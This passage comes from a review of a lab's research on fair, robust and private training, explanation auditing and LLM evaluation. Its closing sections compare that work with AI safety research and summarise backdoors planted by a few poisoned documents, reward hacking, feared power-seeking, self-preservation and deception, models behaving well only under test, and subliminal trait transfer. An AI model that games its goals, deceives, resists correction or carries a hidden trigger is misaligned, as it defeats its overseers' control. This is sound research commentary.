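Take equal opportunity, which compares the groups only on people who merit a positive prediction. Let $L_{1,0}$ and $L_{1,1}$ be the model's loss on such people in groups 0 and 1, $L_0$ its loss on everyone else, and $c$ the fraction of the data with positive labels. FairBatch solves one optimization problem inside another:

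$$\min_{\lambda}\ \left|L_{1,0}(w_\lambda)-L_{1,1}(w_\lambda)\right|$$

$$w_\lambda=\arg\min_{w}\ \lambda L_{1,0}(w)+(c-\lambda)L_{1,1}(w)+(1-c)L_0(w)$$

The second line is ordinary training, which finds the model weights $w$ that suit the batches it receives. The first line chooses $\lambda$, the share of each batch that goes to positive-label members of group 0, so as to close the gap in loss. After each epoch, FairBatch checks which group has the higher loss and moves $\lambda$ by a fixed step $\alpha$:

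$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(L_{1,0}-L_{1,1})$$

With a batch size of 200, as used for COMPAS, and a step of 0.005, the worse-served group would gain one place in each batch every epoch.

Roh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this rule brings $\lambda$ to within one step of its best value. The proof covers a single $\lambda$, but equalized odds and demographic parity need at least two. For these, FairBatch adjusts the $\lambda$ for whichever gap is largest at the time.

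In PyTorch, a common machine learning library, a developer installs FairBatch with one line of code that replaces the component that draws the batches. FairBatch also needs a record of each person's group, which may take much more work.

The tests measure unfairness as the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, so zero is ideal. For equal opportunity on COMPAS, FairBatch cut this gap from 0.239 to 0.022 and left accuracy at 0.681. Adversarial Debiasing reached 0.067 at similar accuracy. On the census data, the gap fell from 0.054 to 0.011 and accuracy from 0.845 to 0.844. Accuracy dropped more for demographic parity on synthetic data, from 0.885 to 0.794, while the gap fell from 0.257 to 0.040.

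FairBatch can also make an already trained model fairer. Roh and colleagues used it to fine-tune a model that predicts age from face photographs, and the equalized-odds gap between racial groups fell from 0.311 to 0.220 with no loss of accuracy. Cutting each group's training data to the size of the smallest group's lowered the gap further, to 0.139, but the resulting model was right less than half the time.

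### Doing without clean data

FairBatch favours the group with the higher loss, even when the loss is high only because of corrupted labels. Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, flipped 10% of the labels in a synthetic dataset, all in one group. FairBatch reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.300 to 0.082 but also reduced accuracy from 0.600 to 0.526.

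Robust training can, in turn, make a model less fair. A method called ITLM treats high-loss examples as probable errors and discards them. In COMPAS, the smallest of the four combinations of gender and label also has the highest loss, so ITLM discards the most examples from that group. On COMPAS with flipped labels, ITLM raised accuracy from 0.503 to 0.536 but widened the equalized-odds gap from 0.123 to 0.145. On the synthetic data, however, it improved both accuracy and fairness.

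Roh and colleagues combine the two methods. Their system discards high-loss examples but caps each group's share of what remains, and FairBatch sets the caps. Finding the best set exactly is a version of the knapsack problem and would take far too long, so the system selects examples from lowest loss to highest, skipping any that would exceed a cap. It doesn't need a clean dataset or a new model architecture, but it does require a rough estimate of the share of labels that are correct. The paper covers only label noise.

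On synthetic data, it matches FR-Train in accuracy and slightly beats it on fairness. COMPAS is less flattering:

| Method (10% of COMPAS labels flipped) | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| FR-Train, clean reference data | 0.620 | 0.074 |
| FR-Train, reference data also 10% flipped | 0.502 | 0.073 |
| FR-Train, flipped reference data cleaned with ITLM | 0.531 | 0.087 |
| Sample selection | 0.521 | 0.044 |

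Clean data raised FR-Train's accuracy by about 12 points, and sample selection recovered little of that gain. An accuracy of 0.521 is barely better than random guessing, so the low gap is not much of an achievement.

The same paper does contain the lab's cleanest test of joint treatment, because one of its baselines has the same components as the new system but runs them in sequence, ITLM first and then FairBatch. Joint treatment seems to matter most when the attacker flips labels in only one group. In that case, the gap on COMPAS was 0.315 for the two-step version and 0.084 for the joint one. When the flipped labels were not confined to one group, the two versions differed little, with gaps of 0.064 and 0.044.

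### Outside comparisons

All these figures come from the lab and its collaborators. The largest outside benchmark, Han, Chi and colleagues' *FFB* (2023), reports 45,079 experiments on methods that build fairness into training, but it does not include FR-Train or FairBatch. It does include adversarial methods related to the part of FR-Train that enforces fairness. For most methods, a developer could control the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by changing one setting. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, which is consistent with the complaints about unstable training.

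Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) include FairBatch as one of 14 methods for reducing bias in *fairlib*, an open-source toolkit, which is modest support for the claim that it is easy to adopt. They also found that, with systematic tuning, several methods beat the results reported in their original papers. A baseline in any comparison, including the lab's, may therefore look weak because it wasn't tuned carefully.

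The datasets also vary between papers. Han and colleagues found that reported accuracy on the census data differed by up to 0.17 between papers, and they attribute this to differences in how papers prepare and split the data. The lab's own papers have the same problem. With 10% of COMPAS labels flipped in one group, plain logistic regression scores 0.631 in the FR-Train paper and 0.513 in the sample selection paper, which uses a smaller version of the dataset. This gap is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

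### Privacy against fairness

The lab's later work adds privacy to the list of objectives. Kim, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *PFGuard*, study generative models that produce synthetic data, which an organisation could release instead of real records. They rely on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the outcome. For a training process $M$, any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $O$:

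$$P(M(D)\in O)\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in O)+\delta$$

The $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, and a lower $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. Leaving $\delta$ aside, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$, the setting for most of the tests. Kim and colleagues correctly call 10 a conventional value, but its formal guarantee is weak.

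Privacy and fairness place conflicting demands on how much a model uses records from small groups. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, limits each record's influence on the model to a maximum $C$, then adds noise in proportion to $C$. Fairness reweighting increases the influence of under-represented records. For example, if a group makes up a quarter of the data but should count for half, each of its records gets a weight of 2. If the weight is applied after the limit, a record's influence can reach $2C$ while the noise is only enough to hide $C$, so the privacy guarantee fails. If the weight is applied before the limit, the limit can reduce the influence back to $C$ and cancel the correction. Raising $C$ preserves more of the correction but requires more noise, which makes the synthetic data worse.

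PFGuard avoids this by putting "teacher" models between the records and the generator. It splits the data into separate subsets and trains one teacher on each, using batches in which every group is equally likely to appear. The generator learns only from the teachers' combined votes, with noise added, and never directly from real records. Each record belongs to only one subset, so it can influence only one teacher, however often it appears in that teacher's batches. The balanced batches therefore don't increase the amount of noise needed. The teachers may have memorized records, so the developer releases only the generator.

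Kim and colleagues recommend splitting the data among no more teachers than there are records in the smallest group, so that each teacher can expect to see at least one of those records. When they broke this rule on images of handwritten digits, accuracy on the rarest digit dropped noticeably.

The main comparison also uses handwritten digits, with rotated images as the minority group. "Imbalance" measures how far the generated groups are from equal size, and a lower FID means more realistic images.

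| Method | $\varepsilon$ used (budget 10) | Imbalance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy only | 10 | 0.383 | 78.0 |
| Privacy + reweighting | 13 | 0.044 | 106.9 |
| DP-SGD-F (fairer DP-SGD) | 11 | 0.494 | 90.2 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt (fairer DP-SGD) | 10 | 0.707 | 127.0 |
| PFGuard | 10 | 0.242 | 83.7 |

PFGuard is the only method that stays within the privacy budget and improves on the private model's balance. Reweighting makes the groups much more equal but exceeds the budget. Kim and colleagues attribute the excess to extra training steps, each of which uses some of the budget. This differs from the failure that the theory describes, and a developer could presumably avoid it by stopping earlier and accepting worse images. Oddly, PFGuard did far better, with an imbalance of 0.041, when it estimated the groups from a small public dataset instead of using the recorded ones.

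Results on other datasets vary. On pictures of clothing, adding PFGuard to one private generator, DataLens, made classifiers trained on its output less accurate. On faces, with a stricter $\varepsilon$ of 1, the researchers made men the minority and trained classifiers on the synthetic images to recognise gender. With one generator, the classifier identified 2% of men correctly. PFGuard raised this to 38%, but accuracy on women fell from 99% to 66% and overall accuracy from 67% to 56%. The researchers call the face results preliminary. For all the paper's figures, they averaged the best three of ten runs to favour the simpler baselines, which often failed. A typical run of PFGuard would therefore probably do worse than the tables suggest.

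The closest test of joint against separate treatment uses the census data to compare PFGuard with FFPDG, which removes bias first and then trains a private generator. At $\varepsilon=1$, PFGuard had an equalized-odds gap of 0.08, against 0.12 for FFPDG, and a demographic parity gap of 0.12, against 0.20. Usefulness was about the same. PFGuard's advantage is real but modest, and it was measured on a dataset that Guha and colleagues want to retire.

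PFGuard's theory supports treating fairness and privacy together more strongly than its scores do, because anyone can check that reweighting after the limit breaks the privacy guarantee on any dataset. Unlike FR-Train, though, PFGuard doesn't merge its two aims into one objective. The teachers handle fairness and the noisy vote handles privacy, so it is arguably a two-step method with the steps in the right places, like MLClean. That supports designing the steps together, which is a weaker claim than that one algorithm must do everything.

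PFGuard also leaves out robustness. It draws records from small groups more often and, like FairBatch, cannot check whether they are genuine, so it could amplify the damage if an attacker poisoned a small group's records.

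## Evaluation, language models and AI safety

FR-Train and FairBatch only help groups that a developer has already named, whereas Slice Finder searches for the groups that a finished model serves badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which Whang began at Google Research and continued at KAIST.

### Slice Finder

Slice Finder looks for slices with three properties. A slice must be interpretable, meaning that a few feature values define it, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It must be large enough to matter. The model must also do clearly worse on it than on the rest of the data. Whang and colleagues describe this last condition as lower accuracy, but the original test compares losses:

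$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\ \frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here $\psi(S)$ is the average loss on the slice, $\psi(S')$ is the average loss on the rest of the data, and the two $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much individual losses vary. The effect size is $\phi$. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

A second test checks whether the gap is statistically significant. A search may involve thousands of tests, and with a 5% error rate, just eight give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Slice Finder therefore keeps an error allowance. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds to it.

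Chung and colleagues give an example from the census data, where a model predicts who earns more than $50,000.

| Slice | People | Loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | n/a |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | -0.29 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The model does worse for men, which Chung and colleagues treat as a sign of discrimination. A model can be more accurate for one group than another and still satisfy equalized odds, though they argue that it can't. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of high earners and 90% of low earners among both men and women, which satisfies equalized odds. If 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, its accuracy is 81% for men and 87% for women. A flagged slice is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't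 prove that the model is unfair.

One of Slice Finder's two search methods trains a decision tree, which splits the data by one feature at a time. This is fast, but the resulting slices can't overlap, so the tree can't return both "men" and "people with doctorates". If the tree splits by gender first, a slice defined by education alone is also harder to find.

The second method, lattice search, checks every slice defined by one feature value, then adds a second value to the slices it didn't flag, and so on. It finds overlapping slices but takes longer, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Since it doesn't subdivide flagged slices, if it flags men, it won't report that the model does far worse for men with doctorates.

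To test both methods, Chung and colleagues chose slices at random and flipped each label in them with 50% probability. On artificial data, lattice search located these slices more accurately than the decision tree did, and both easily beat a method that clusters similar examples. In their comparison on real data, they set the minimum effect size at 0.4, which none of the slices in the table would have met. Whether a model appears flawed can therefore depend on where the developer sets this threshold.

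### Explanations that depend on the data format

A developer who finds a bad slice will want to know why the model fails there. A popular tool called SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $f(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The share for feature $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

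SHAP averages how much the output changes when feature $i$ is added to the known features, over all possible orders of revealing the features.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) show in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that the format of the data can change these shares. Suppose a lender rejects Ann, who is 30, and few other applicants in its data are that young. SHAP gives her age a lot of weight. If the lender instead records her age as "under 50", a range that includes most other applicants, the weight falls. In a real case from US census data, the researchers grouped ages into 12 ranges, and age fell from the most important feature to the fifth for one person, even though the model and its prediction for that person stayed the same.

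A dishonest lender could exploit this to hide age discrimination from an auditor. Hwang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the age ranges that make age look least important. Even with these ranges, at least 88% of explanations matched the model's original predictions, so an auditor might not notice. They offer no technical defence but recommend that audits also cover how the company prepared its data. The attack is a good argument for what Whang and colleagues call breadth, because a choice at one stage can mislead someone checking the model at another.

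The evidence on ordinary recoding is mixed. When age was the most important feature, Hwang and colleagues found that replacing ages with plain ranges often moved it down three to five places, although they trained a new model on the recoded ages each time. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a test from outside the lab, found that grouping numbers into ranges materially changed the SHAP explanations for a large majority of individuals but barely changed the ranking of features. Even rankings that are usually stable won't reassure an auditor, because a dishonest company needs only one format that lowers a feature's rank.

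### Testing language models with databases

A language model can give a correct answer with a false explanation. *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns databases into tests that check both, using two kinds of rules that databases already contain.

The first is a functional dependency, in which the values in some columns determine the value in another. In a film database, the release year, a star and the director can determine the title. A program can therefore generate a question about whether there is a 2009 film directed by James Cameron that stars CCH Pounder. The model should answer yes, and its explanation should mention *Avatar*.

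The second is a foreign key, which links one table to another, for example films to directors. With this link, the program can generate questions with several steps, such as whether the director of the first Harry Potter film was born in the 1950s, and then check that the explanation names Chris Columbus.

Oh and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, which newer models have since surpassed. They also asked the models negated questions, such as whether it is true that no such film exists. The table gives the results for films.

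| Model | Right answer | Named the right film | Right answer when negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 81% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 81% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 30% | 87% | 15% |
| Gemini Pro | 28% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5% | 53% | 100% |

Llama 2 and Mistral got perfect scores on the negated questions because they tended to answer no to everything. The models' scores are not strictly comparable, since the researchers tested each model only on films that its own responses identified as familiar.

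Oh and colleagues conclude that models' explanations tend to be worse than their answers. This broadly holds for their questions about airports, music and books, but five of the six models explained better than they answered on the ordinary film questions. Claude 3 Sonnet's explanations named the right film 87% of the time, but only 30% of its answers were correct.

A further experiment provides the best reason to check explanations. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on questions about soccer players, and its accuracy on ordinary questions about airports rose from 13% to 94%, but its explanations contained the expected fact only 9% of the time. The model had probably learned to answer from the wording, since the right answer is always yes for ordinary questions and no for negated ones.

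ERBench checks only for keywords, so an explanation that names the right film can pass even if everything else in it is wrong. This seems to be rare, since the researchers read 500 responses from each model and agreed with the automated check on 93% to 97% of them. Even a correct explanation doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

### Reducing the alignment tax

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that people preferred. This training can cause an alignment tax, in which the model loses some of its general ability. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue that some pairs do more damage than others and that developers should leave out the more harmful ones. The paper is a collaboration with Microsoft Research Asia, and the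 Data Intelligence Lab announced in December 2026 that the AAAI 2027 conference had accepted it.

Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score with three parts. The first is the margin by which the model already favours one response:

$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The bars give a response's length in tokens (words or parts of words), and $\pi$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. If the margin is large and positive, the model has little left to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong existing preference. Training on either kind of pair can change the model a lot for little benefit.

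The second part is the difference in length between the two responses, which can obscure the difference in quality when it is large. The third is how closely the pair's vocabulary resembles that of general test material. BALIGN scales the three parts, adds them with an adjustable weight on the third, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores.

Kim and colleagues tested each part by training separate models on different fifths of the data. The model trained on the fifth with the riskiest margins lost 3.48 points of general ability, compared with 0.08 for the safest fifth. Length had a similar but smaller effect. Vocabulary did not have the effect their theory predicts. Models learned less about human preferences from pairs that resembled the general material, but they didn't forget more.

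The table shows the main results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained to be harmless.

| Training data | General ability lost (points) | Alignment gained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the reduction in the tax comes from using less data, since a random 5% of the pairs does almost as well as BALIGN on general ability. BALIGN's main advantage here is that the model learns more from the same number of pairs.

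"Alignment" in this table means the share of new pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. With BALIGN, that share rose from 45% to 56%, so the model still ranked 44% of pairs incorrectly. The measure also doesn't directly assess what the model writes when someone uses it.

### How this compares with AI safety research

The 2021 paper by Whang and colleagues cites several works on data poisoning but none on alignment. Six months later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided research on machine learning safety into four problems.

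| Problem | Overlap with the lab's 2021 objectives | Absent from them |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | resisting attackers | rare and extreme events; inputs that fool a finished model |
| Monitoring | poisoned training data; explaining models | hidden capabilities; deceptive models |
| Alignment | fairness, as one human value among many | models that exploit flaws in their goals or pursue unintended ones |
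| Systemic safety | none | AI for cyber defence and for better decisions by institutions |

The lab treats poisoning as a robustness problem, but Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it mainly under monitoring because it can plant a backdoor. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present.

The largest gap is in alignment. The lab's systems assume that the developer has chosen a good measure of success, such as demographic parity, and then help the model score well on it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a model may find ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They cite a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without ever finishing the race. They also warn that future systems could develop unintended goals, such as gaining power or preserving themselves,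 and learn to deceive people because deception wins approval.

The lab's later work narrows the gap a little. ERBench fits their call for tools that detect when a model is making things up, and BALIGN deals with training on human preferences. But Slice Finder and ERBench evaluate a model by its behaviour on test questions, so neither would detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

These omissions were reasonable in 2021, when the lab worked mostly on classifiers, because a model that predicts incomes has no opportunity to seek power. The omissions are harder to justify now that the lab's mission includes agentic AI and "Safe" AI. The lab's publication list from March 2026 contains no title about deceptive models or unintended goals.

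### Does fixing the data work for large models?

Research from outside the lab suggests that fixing the data first can work well against some dangers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about weapons-relevant biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data.

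The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps, while attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

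Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful text, did prevent this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filtering also seems to work better for some problems than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that removing whole fields of science can build durable safeguards, but filtering for tendencies such as toxicity does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of filtering for tendencies, but warns that such experiments are expensive, slow and error-prone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering can lower data quality.

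A filter may also have to find very small amounts of bad data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, whereas the lab flipped 10% of the labels in its tests of FR-Train.

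Language models can pass some traits to other models through data that looks harmless, an effect known as subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments, in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model trained on this data also came to prefer owls. The 2026 study found the same effect when the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, even ones that contradicted the preference. A keyword search of the paraphrases found no trace of the preference.

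*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. Much of this research uses similar models as teacher and student, which limits how far the results apply. But *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which biases passed between different model families, and none of the defences they tried reliably detected those biases in the data.

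In these experiments, the trait comes from the data, as Whang and colleagues might expect, but a developer can't remove it by deleting suspicious examples. Knowing which model generated the data would help. Whang and colleagues suggested in 2021 that records of where data came from could help explain a model's results, and such records may be more useful here than another filter.
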